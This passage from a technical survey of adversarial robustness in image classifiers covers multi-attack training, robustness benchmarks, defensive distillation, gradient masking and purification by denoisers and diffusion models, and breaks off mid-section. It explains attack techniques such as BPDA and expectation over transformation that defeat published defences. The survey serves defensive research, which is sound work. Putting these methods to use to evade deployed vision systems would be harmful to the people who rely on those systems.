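|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, wide ResNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 71.0% | ℓ1, 7.8 | 16.4% |
| The same network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 71.0% | Rotation up to 30°, shift up to 3 pixels | about 9% |
| *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 50.7% | ℓ1, 12 | 16.0% |
| The same architecture | ℓ2, 0.5 | 61.6% | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 28.3% |
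| Dai and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 51.0% | StAdv | 6.3% |
| The same network | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 51.0% | Simulated snow | 36.8% |
| The same network | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 51.0% | ReColor | 56.3% |

Tramèr and Boneh's undefended network had 95.7% clean accuracy, 0% under the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, and 5.9% under rotation and shift. The ℓ∞-trained network's recovered share is therefore 74% for the ℓ∞ attack, 17% for the ℓ1 attack and about 3% for rotation and shift. A network trained on rotated and shifted images had about 83% accuracy on such images but 0% under the ℓ∞ attack.

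The drops in accuracy depend partly on how strong the experimenter makes each attack. Colour changes and ℓ∞ changes have no common scale, so an accuracy of 56.3% under ReColor doesn't mean that ℓ∞ training protects better against colour changes than against ℓ∞ changes. A fairer summary counts only the images that the network classifies correctly under every attack. Dai and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network had an average accuracy of 48.7% over twelve attacks, but it classified only 1.3% of the images correctly under all twelve.

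Tests in a norm that the training did not include can overstate a network's accuracy. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network seemed to have 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, but an attack that uses only the predicted labels cut this to 14.0%. The gap comes from the thresholding that protects such networks from ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ2 attacker can push a few background pixels past the threshold of 0.3, but the gradient for those pixels is zero until they reach it, so PGD can't identify which ones to change.

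### Patches and printed objects

A visible patch far exceeds all of these budgets. If an attacker covers a 5-by-5 square of a CIFAR-10 image, only 2.4% of its area, and changes each of the 75 values by 0.5, the ℓ∞ size of the change is 0.5, sixteen times the usual budget. The ℓ2 size is 4.3, against a budget of 0.5, and the ℓ1 size is 37.5, against a budget of 12.

Zhao and Stamm showed with stickered road signs that such attacks work on real objects. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) cites attacks on road-sign classifiers with carefully placed patches and on face recognition with altered spectacle frames. It explains that general benchmarks leave these attacks out because somebody has to make the object and each attack suits only one kind of picture.

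Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik tested PGD-trained networks against sticker and spectacle attacks in 2020 and found that the training gave very little protection. They instead trained networks on images in which an attacker had placed and coloured a small rectangle, and this worked much better against both attacks.

A printed attack also has to work despite changes in angle, distance and light. Researchers first hoped these changes would make adversarial examples harmless, but attackers then began to optimise their images over many simulated views at once.

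### Training on several attacks

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of adding the missing attacks to the training. Both begin by running every attack separately on each training image. The "max" method then trains on whichever altered image has the highest loss, and the "average" method trains on all of them. With n attacks, generating the altered images takes about n times as much computation as with one.

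On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the max method on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks classified 61.1% of images correctly under both attacks, compared with 16.4% after ℓ∞ training alone. The recovered share against an attacker who can choose either norm rose from 17% to 64%. Accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack alone fell from 71.0% to 65.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.2%. A network that matched each single-attack network on the attack it was trained for could have reached 66.2% under both.

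*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* combines the norms inside a single attack, called multi steepest descent:

1. Compute the gradient at the current altered image.
2. For each norm, take the step that suits it: the signs of all the slopes for ℓ∞, the gradient direction for ℓ2, and only the steepest slopes for ℓ1.
3. Project each result back within the budget of its own norm.
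4. Keep whichever of the three images has the highest loss, and repeat from there.

The attack can switch norms from one step to the next, so it can reach images that separate attacks would miss. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
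| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

With multi steepest descent, accuracy under the original ℓ∞ attack fell by 2.7 points, which is within the sampling error. On MNIST it fell much further, from 90.3% to 62.7%, probably because the thresholds that stop ℓ∞ changes are little use against the other attacks. MNIST accuracy under all three attacks rose from 3.7% to 58.4%.

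An attacker can also combine two kinds of change in one image, for instance half the permitted rotation with half the ℓ∞ budget. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on both rotations and ℓ∞ changes. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes helped the attacker less, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. This agrees with their proof that for linear classifiers such a mixture is no stronger than the better of the two attacks.

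Recent work still treats the conflict between attacks as the main obstacle. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures how training an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network on each of 21 attacks affects its robustness to the others. Further training on one attack, called pixel, lowered the network's robustness even to pixel itself. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to an existing method for several norms. It claims the highest accuracy so far under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together, for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 at two sets of perturbation budgets.

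### Training within a perceptual distance

In 2021, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed adversarial training meant to cover every change that people would hardly notice, rather than a list of attacks. They pass the original and the altered image through a neural network and measure the distance between the two sets of internal activations. This distance tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. The training attack searches for the altered image with the highest loss within a fixed perceptual distance of the original, and the rest is ordinary adversarial training. A slight warp or shift of colour may fall within this limit even if it changes the pixels a lot.

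The trainer needs no knowledge of future attacks and never has to update the model. The weakness, according to Dai and colleagues, is that methods of this type don't reach high accuracy across attacks. The measure itself also comes from a neural network, so an attacker may find changes that it misjudges. (Supporters of purification hope for the same breadth from cleaning the image before the model classifies it.)

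### Updating a model as new attacks appear

Dai and colleagues assume that the defender learns about attacks one at a time and has to respond quickly. They train the model on the first known attack for 100 epochs, then fine-tune it for 10 epochs each time a new attack appears. Fine-tuning on only the new attack makes the model lose its robustness to the old ones. To prevent this, they draw one known attack for each batch, and they draw attacks with the highest recent loss more often.

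They also add a penalty during both stages:

λ × average over the images of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂,

where h gives the network's scores before softmax, x′ is the attacked image and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The reasoning is that if neither of two attacks can move the scores far, the losses under both stay close to the clean loss and so to each other. Dai and colleagues prove a bound of this form. However, the bound includes how far the unseen attack moves the scores, which nobody can measure in advance, so it doesn't guarantee protection.

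The sequence in their main CIFAR-10 experiment was ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor:

| Stage | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ℓ2 | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| Then StAdv only | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| Then ℓ∞ only | 88.0% | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| Trained on ℓ2, with penalty | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% |
| After all four, with penalty and mixed batches | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% |

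Without safeguards, each update undid much of the previous one, but with them the final model lost less than two points of accuracy under the original ℓ2 attack. The penalty also raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2% before the model had trained on that attack, though it lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

The final model withstood all four attacks on 34.9% of images. Training from scratch with the max method reached 37.4%, but took 61 hours instead of 27. Training the first model took most of the 27 hours, and each update took about three. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch also worked better than updating, so continual training is mainly useful for responding quickly to new attacks.

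### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

Kang and colleagues built ImageNet-UA to test models against attacks absent from their training. The first version had six: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker optimises each effect, for instance the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. Optimised snow was lighter than random snow but reduced accuracy more.

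To put different attacks on one scale, the benchmark compares a model with others that had trained on the attack. For each attack it uses six strengths:

score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack).

A score of 50 means that the model has half the accuracy of a specialist. Kang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and averaged its scores over the six attacks:

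| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training at moderate ℓ∞ budgets also helped against quite different attacks. At larger budgets, the score against ℓ∞ attacks kept rising for a while, but the score against unforeseen attacks fell, which a test using only ℓ∞ attacks would have missed. ℓ2 training generalised best, though it did little against fog. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice the computation and raised the best mean score only to 50.9. All these tests required the attacker to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so the scores probably overstate robustness.

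A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* expands the set to nineteen attacks. Another benchmark, MultiRobustBench from 2023, tests 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. According to Talluri's summary, its main result is that the models do worse than random guessing when the attacker can choose the worst attack for each image. A model can do worse than guessing because an attacker can steer it towards wrong answers but can't influence a random guess. Talluri also tested leading CIFAR-10 models and found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case accuracy.

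### Do small-norm attacks matter in practice?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most defence papers study abstract games unconnected to any specific security problem. An attacker who wants to get a picture past a filter can usually use any picture that serves the purpose, even an obviously altered one, and rarely has to start from a particular image and stay within 8/255 of it. This argument fits the cropped and blurred phishing pages that NIST describes. It also fits the advertisers, mentioned by Kang and colleagues, who change the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones.

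Defenders of the small-norm test reply that it is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can change an image in any way can also make small changes, so a model that fails against small changes is not secure against that attacker either. The test also has exact rules, which let outsiders check a claim, and it is hard to write equally exact rules for "any picture that serves the purpose". Tramèr and Boneh add that it is "somewhat unfair" to say that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model overfits to ℓ∞ attacks, because it does exactly what they trained it to do.

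The measurements partly support the reply. The mean score on ImageNet-UA tripled with moderate ℓ∞ training, so the small-norm test has some relevance to other attacks. But the score fell when the training budget rose further, so a higher place on an ℓ∞ leaderboard may come with less protection against other attacks. The argument that the test is a minimum also assumes the attacker can set individual pixel values. That is true of someone who uploads a file but not of someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, so a test with stickers is the more relevant minimum for a camera that reads signs.

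## Defences that change training without using attacked images

Adversarial training needs several times as much computation for each update, and it protects best against the kind of attack used in training. A defence that changed only the network or the way it learns, without generating attacked images, would avoid both drawbacks. Researchers have proposed many such defences since 2015, and some reported higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training. When other researchers re-tested these defences, most lost nearly all of their accuracy under attack. Usually the defence had hidden the gradient that attackers use to find adversarial examples, but the examples still existed.

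### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink a network: a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, gave both networks the same architecture and used the procedure as a defence. It relies on a number called the temperature, T. The softmax divides each of the network's scores z by T before turning them into probabilities:

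pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all classes j).

An ordinary classifier uses T = 1. Scores of 10, 7 and 4 then give probabilities of 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At T = 100, the same scores give 34.3%, 33.3% and 32.3%, so a high temperature makes the output less decisive. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities for every class. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
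3. Train a second network, the student, at the same temperature. Its loss is −Σ sᵢ log pᵢ, where sᵢ is the soft label for class i, so it learns to reproduce all of the teacher's probabilities.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the student as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues expected two benefits. Soft labels contain information about which classes look alike, which should keep the student from overfitting the training images. A higher temperature also makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel if the scores stay the same. They thought the student's weights would preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but called this an intuition that needed further analysis.

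To test the defence, they used an attack that changes a few pixel values by a large amount, up to 112 values per image. They attacked 100 images from each dataset nine times, once for every wrong class, and counted how often the network gave the class that the attacker wanted:

| Training | Successful attacks, MNIST | Successful attacks, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
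| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At a temperature of T = 100, distillation cut the number of successful attacks by 99.5% on MNIST and 94.2% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. At T = 20, it went from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

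These reductions count attempts rather than images, so they aren't recovered shares. On CIFAR-10, 5.11% of 900 attempts is 46 successes, which could have fooled as many as 46 of the 100 images. In the table, distillation at T = 1 gave almost no protection, which suggests that most of the protection came from the high temperature.

A few months later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported similar results against FGSM. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100.

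### How large scores hide the gradient

The sensitivity argument depends on the scores staying the same as the temperature rises, but training changes them. At T = 100, a teacher must produce scores about 100 times larger to become confident in the correct class, for example 1,000, 700 and 400 instead of 10, 7 and 4. Its soft labels are then 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2% again, and the student learns to produce equally large scores to match those labels.

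When T returns to 1, these scores go into the softmax undivided. The second class gets a probability of about e^(−300), or 5 × 10^(−131), which the computer rounds to zero, as in the earlier example of AutoAttack's losses.

The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is

∇ₓL = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)·∇ₓzᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With the original scores, the factors pᵢ − yᵢ are −0.050, 0.047 and 0.002. With the enlarged scores, all three are zero after rounding, and so is the gradient. FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, so a tiny gradient would serve it as well as a large one. But the sign of zero is zero, and FGSM then returns the image unaltered.

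Enlarging the scores does not remove the adversarial examples. A small change to the image that would have moved the original scores to 8, 8.5 and 4 moves the enlarged ones to 800, 850 and 400, and the network gives the wrong label in both cases.

Measurements on real networks fit this account. Papernot and colleagues found that distillation at T = 100 raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average slope below 10^(−40) from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. They interpreted this as evidence of a smoother classifier. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the scores' absolute values on MNIST averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

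### The re-test

Carlini and Wagner repaired the original attack by dividing the scores by T before the softmax when computing the gradient. They also simplified how it chooses pixels. On MNIST at T = 100, the repaired attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, so the distilled network was no safer.

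Using the scores directly, without the softmax, was not enough to repair the attack. The original attack compares how much a pixel raises the score of the target class with how much it raises the scores of all the other classes. A change from −100 to −90 in the score of a very unlikely class does not affect the label, but the attack gives it the same weight as an equal change in one of the highest scores. Distillation enlarges these irrelevant changes too, which can make the attack reject useful pixels.

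In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner went on to design three new attacks, one of which Prakash and colleagues later used to test pixel deflection. All three succeeded on every image against distilled networks. Since the attacks had no fixed budget, the size of the changes is more informative than the success rate. These are the average changes, on a 0-to-1 scale, needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class:

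| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

On CIFAR-10 the attacker had to make changes nearly twice as large, so distillation may have had some effect. But the size of these changes, 0.023 or about 6/255, is still within the usual budget of 8/255.

Rounding to zero is only part of the reason that FGSM fails. When Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T for FGSM as well, distillation still stopped the attack, and they could not explain why. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) says that Papernot and colleagues later extended their method to deal with its numerical instabilities. It also classes distillation as a form of gradient masking.

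### Three ways to mask a gradient

A defence masks gradients if adversarial examples still exist but an attacker can't use gradients to find them. A network can come to mask gradients through training, as distilled networks do. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner concentrate on defences whose design makes masking inevitable. They distinguish three forms of masking and describe an attack for each. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also uses these three forms.

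**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step function. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. Most small changes to a pixel leave its code unchanged, so the gradient is zero except where the code jumps, such as at 0.7.

An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the network's output, but replaces the step function with a similar smooth one to compute the gradient. For thermometer encoding, a ramp can replace each step. If a component returns almost the same image it receives, the attacker can treat its slope as 1. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but they usually point in a useful direction. The attack works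 much less well if the attacker also uses the smooth function to compute the output, because it then targets a different system.

**Random gradients** come from a defence that makes random choices each time it classifies an image. An attacker who computes one gradient learns about one set of choices, and the system makes new ones when it receives the altered image. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead raises the average loss over the random choices, t:

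∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)].

In practice, the attacker computes several gradients with fresh random choices and averages them. Suppose the slope for one pixel value is equally likely to be +1.5 or −0.5. Its average is +0.5, so the attacker should raise the value. A single gradient has the right sign only half the time, but the average of ten has the right sign about 95% of the time.

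**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence processes the image in a long loop. The slope through the loop is the product of the slopes of its steps. A hundred steps with a slope of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and a hundred with a slope of 1.1 give nearly 14,000. The attacker can use BPDA to replace the loop with something simpler in the gradient calculation, or search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so that the calculation can skip it.

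### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common masking was, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences that were accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and claimed white-box robustness without a proof. This set is better evidence of how often defences of the time failed than the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues later chose for variety.

| Defence | Form of masking | Dataset | Accuracy in re-test |
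|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring images | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Dropping internal signals at random | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Resizing and padding at random | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a generative image cleaner | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
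| Defense-GAN, another generative cleaner | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Seven of the nine relied on masking. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and Defense-GAN partly. The two that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their claims. Cascade adversarial training was weak all the same: its 15% is for a budget of 0.015, at which PGD training keeps more than 70%. (The budgets differ between rows, so the figures don't rank the defences.)

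Thermometer encoding also shows how masking can make adversarial training less effective. The original tests on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031, reported 50% accuracy with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. Images made on a different network reduced the 80% to 67%, doing more damage than the white-box attack, which was a warning sign of masking. With BPDA, accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% with adversarial training, well below the level of adversarial training without the encoding. The network had trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened, so its training had not included the kind of images that BPDA finds.

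The defence that drops internal signals at random was originally tested with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each of many steps and reduced its accuracy to 9% at half the usual perturbation budget and 0% at the full budget. For random resizing, the designers had considered an attack over many random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. EOT, an attack of this kind, reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

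### The bottom of the leaderboard

The five lowest-ranked defences in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table of April 2026 all try to gain robustness by reshaping a network's internal signals or gradients:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Manifold regularisation | 90.84% | 1.35% | 1.35% |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.16% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
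| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| ClusTR | 91.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Jacobian regularisation trains the network so that the gradients of its outputs with respect to the pixels look like a natural image. ClusTR trains the network to cluster its internal representations of similar images. Both keep high clean accuracy, but AutoAttack alone defeated them, and they recover 0.3% and 0%, respectively, of the accuracy that RobustBench's undefended model loses.

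k-Winners-Take-All is different because it does mask gradients. A slight change to the image can alter which signals are largest, and the output then jumps, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. The 7.40% comes from an evaluation that included 30 restarts of Square Attack.

One 2019 network of this general kind, whose training penalises sharp bends in the loss around each image, did better. Its robust accuracy is 38.50%, which is 5.5 points below that of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and its recovered share is 40.6%.

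### Adding adversarial training to other defences

Adversarial training might still improve a network that uses distillation or a similar method, even if those methods give little protection alone. A small MNIST experiment, published in a journal of student research in July 2026, tested this by comparing networks with no other defence, with distillation at T = 20, and with a method labelled gradient masking, each with and without FGSM training. For the largest networks, which had six convolutional layers, FGSM training raised accuracy on attacked test images by 10.4 points with no other defence, 4.6 points with distillation and 2.21 points with gradient masking.

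The name "gradient masking" is misleading for this method, which adds noise to the gradients that update the weights during training. The noise doesn't prevent an attacker from computing exact gradients for the finished network.

The experiment gives little evidence about robustness. It used only FGSM, with a budget of 0.03, about a tenth of the usual budget for MNIST. The same attack produced both the training and the test images, and the experiment included no multi-step or adaptive attack to rule out label leaking. The significance tests also compare one trained network with another, so they can't show whether repeating the training would give similar gains.

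The article also doesn't specify which network the attacker used to make the test images. Its significance test compares two networks' predictions on the same images, which suggests a fixed attack set. If so, at least one network in each comparison was tested on images made using another network's gradients instead of its own. If the attacker made new images for each network, distillation may have weakened the attack by shrinking the gradients. Either possibility could explain why FGSM training seemed to add less to the other two methods. The results are therefore consistent with adding adversarial training to other defences, but they don't show that those defences contribute anything under a strong attack.

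### A claim from 2026: oscillating networks

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, claim much stronger results without attacked images. They report 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, higher than the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network and the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues report.

Their network replaces ordinary internal signals with oscillators, which are arrows that can turn but not change length. Each arrow starts in a random direction and turns over several steps in response to the image and neighbouring arrows. If an attack turns one arrow from 10° to 50° while its neighbours stay at 10°, the neighbours can pull it back. The researchers first train the network without labels for 400 epochs, by making it predict the representation of one altered version of an image from another altered version.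 They then train it with labels for another 400 epochs.

Because the starting directions are random, they used a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients at each step, which is EOT. They also made PGD images on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on the oscillating networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack with EOT | Transferred PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% | Not applicable |
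| Oscillators only | 84.99% | 64.98% | 67.05% |
| Oscillators with predictive pretraining | 86.81% | 76.63% | 70.59% |

In the last row, transferred images lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did, the same warning sign seen with thermometer encoding. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59%, and the recovered share is at most 74.5% instead of 80.9%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further.

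They argue that the gradients are informative because Square Attack, which doesn't use them, left accuracy higher, at 81.81%. The transferred images suggest the opposite. PGD images from an undefended network lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network by only 1.3 points, but they lowered the oscillating network's accuracy by 16.2. Pretraining also raised accuracy by 11.7 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.5 on transferred images, so much of its apparent benefit may come from gradient masking.

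A separate PGD test with five restarts gave 79.80% accuracy after 10 steps, 76.51% after 50 and 76.10% after 100. Habibi and colleagues take the steady decline as a good sign. It also means the attack was still finding new adversarial examples when it stopped.

The result depends heavily on restricting the network's arrows to turning in a plane. When the researchers let them turn in four dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and accuracy under attack fell to 0.03%. They conjecture that arrows in a plane have too little freedom to follow an attack independently of their neighbours. The two-dimensional version may also mainly make the gradients harder to use. An outside tester could check this by making adversarial images on the four-dimensional network, where the gradients clearly work, and trying them on the two-dimensional one.

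## Cleaning the image before it is classified

Purification processes each image to try to remove whatever an attacker added, then passes it to the existing classifier, whereas adversarial training and the oscillating network replace the classifier. The owner of a finished model can add a cleaning step without retraining anything or knowing which attack to expect. Some early results looked excellent, such as the 98% recovery that Prakash and colleagues reported for pixel deflection. But the cleaner is part of the system, so a fair test has to attack the cleaner and classifier together. Computing such an attack is very demanding for the most elaborate cleaners, and researchers needed several attempts to do it properly.

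### Compression and rounding

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds fine patterns most coarsely, because people hardly notice them. Adversarial changes are often mostly fine detail, so compression removes part of them.

Reducing the colour depth rounds the pixel values. Suppose a defender allows only 8 levels per value instead of 256, so that the levels are about 36 steps apart. If an attacker raises a value by 8 steps, the rounded value stays the same about 78% of the time and rises by 36 steps the other 22%. The average change is still 8, so if a classifier adds up evidence from thousands of pixels, the attack shifts the total by nearly as much as before. Rounding works much better on MNIST, for the same reason that the thresholds Mądry and colleagues found in their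 network work there.

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, quote an earlier comparison of four simple cleaners by Kao and colleagues. It measures the share of successful attacks that each cleaner put right. These are the CIFAR-10 results (BIM is PGD without the random start):

| Cleaning step | FGSM | BIM, ℓ∞ | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
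|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 9.3% | 5.1% | 40.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 27.9% | 32.2% | 27.7% |
| Turning random pixels black | 19.0% | 18.0% | 25.0% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 45.5% | 61.7% | 73.1% |

(An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to a shorter code and rebuilds it.)

JPEG compression and the autoencoder did best against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. The changed image lies just past the boundary between two classes, so a slight disturbance can push it back. Prakash and colleagues got their 98% against the same attack.

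None of these attacks took the cleaner into account. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to account for a set of image transformations that included JPEG compression, and accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%.

### Trained denoisers

A denoiser is a network trained on pairs of attacked and clean images to turn the attacked image into the clean one. Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, built one around the wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse version and three sets of fine detail. Attacks mostly altered the fine detail, but the classifier also relies on it, so deleting it would lower accuracy on clean images. Their network instead combines the detail with the coarse image at three scales and reconstructs a clean picture. They then retrained the classifier on denoised images.

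On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 classified 92.11% of unaltered images correctly, but only 1.31% after an attack called MI-FGSM (iterated FGSM with momentum). The full defence raised accuracy to 83.95%, recovering 91% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Without the retrained classifier, accuracy was 68.75% and the share recovered was 74%, so a good part of the result comes from retraining rather than from cleaning.

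Pramanick and colleagues don't describe recomputing the attack through the denoiser, and their figures look like results on a fixed set of attacked images. With the denoiser alone, accuracy was higher under PGD (74.81%) than under single-step FGSM (71.71%), although an attack with many steps should do more damage. In their comparison, plain adversarial training also scored 64.81% under PGD at a test budget of 0.05, or nearly 13/255, whereas Mądry and colleagues' much-tested network reached only 45.8% at the smaller budget of 8/255. The 83.95% is therefore good evidence about an attacker who doesn't know about the denoiser, but weak evidence about one who does.

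### Redrawing the image with a generator

Defense-GAN, from 2018, doesn't try to repair the image. It trains a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z into a picture, on clean images only. To clean an image x, it searches for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²,

and gives the classifier G(z) instead of x. If the generator can only draw ordinary digits, the redrawn picture should have no room for an adversarial change.

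Defense-GAN's generator may be unable to produce some legitimate images, which lowers accuracy on clean images. It may also be able to produce images that the classifier gets wrong, and an attacker can search for those directly. Athalye and colleagues reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%. The defence is also slow because it has to search for a matching generator output from scratch for each image.

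Defense-VAE, also from 2018, replaces the search with a variational autoencoder, which encodes and redraws the image in a single pass. It reportedly regains almost all of the lost accuracy. The single pass also makes attacks faster, because every step is differentiable and PGD can run through the encoder, decoder and classifier together. The defence is robust only if it keeps its accuracy under that attack.

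### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion models, which also supply generated images for adversarial training, are much better at generating varied and realistic pictures. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used one to clean images and called the method DiffPure. It adds enough random noise to the image to cover the attacker's change, then has the diffusion model remove all the noise.

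The forward step is a single formula:

x(t\*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · noise.

Here x′ is the attacked image, the noise is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t\* rises. If β(t) is the rate at which the process adds noise, then α = exp(−∫β(t) dt), where the integral runs from 0 to t\*.

The reverse process starts from x(t\*) and returns to t = 0 in many small steps of length Δ. Each one computes

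x ← x + ½βΔ·(x + 2s(x, t)) + √(βΔ) · fresh noise.

The term s(x, t), called the score, is the diffusion network's estimate of the direction in which to move x to make it a more probable picture at that noise level. After the last step, an ordinary classifier labels the result.

### Choosing the noise level

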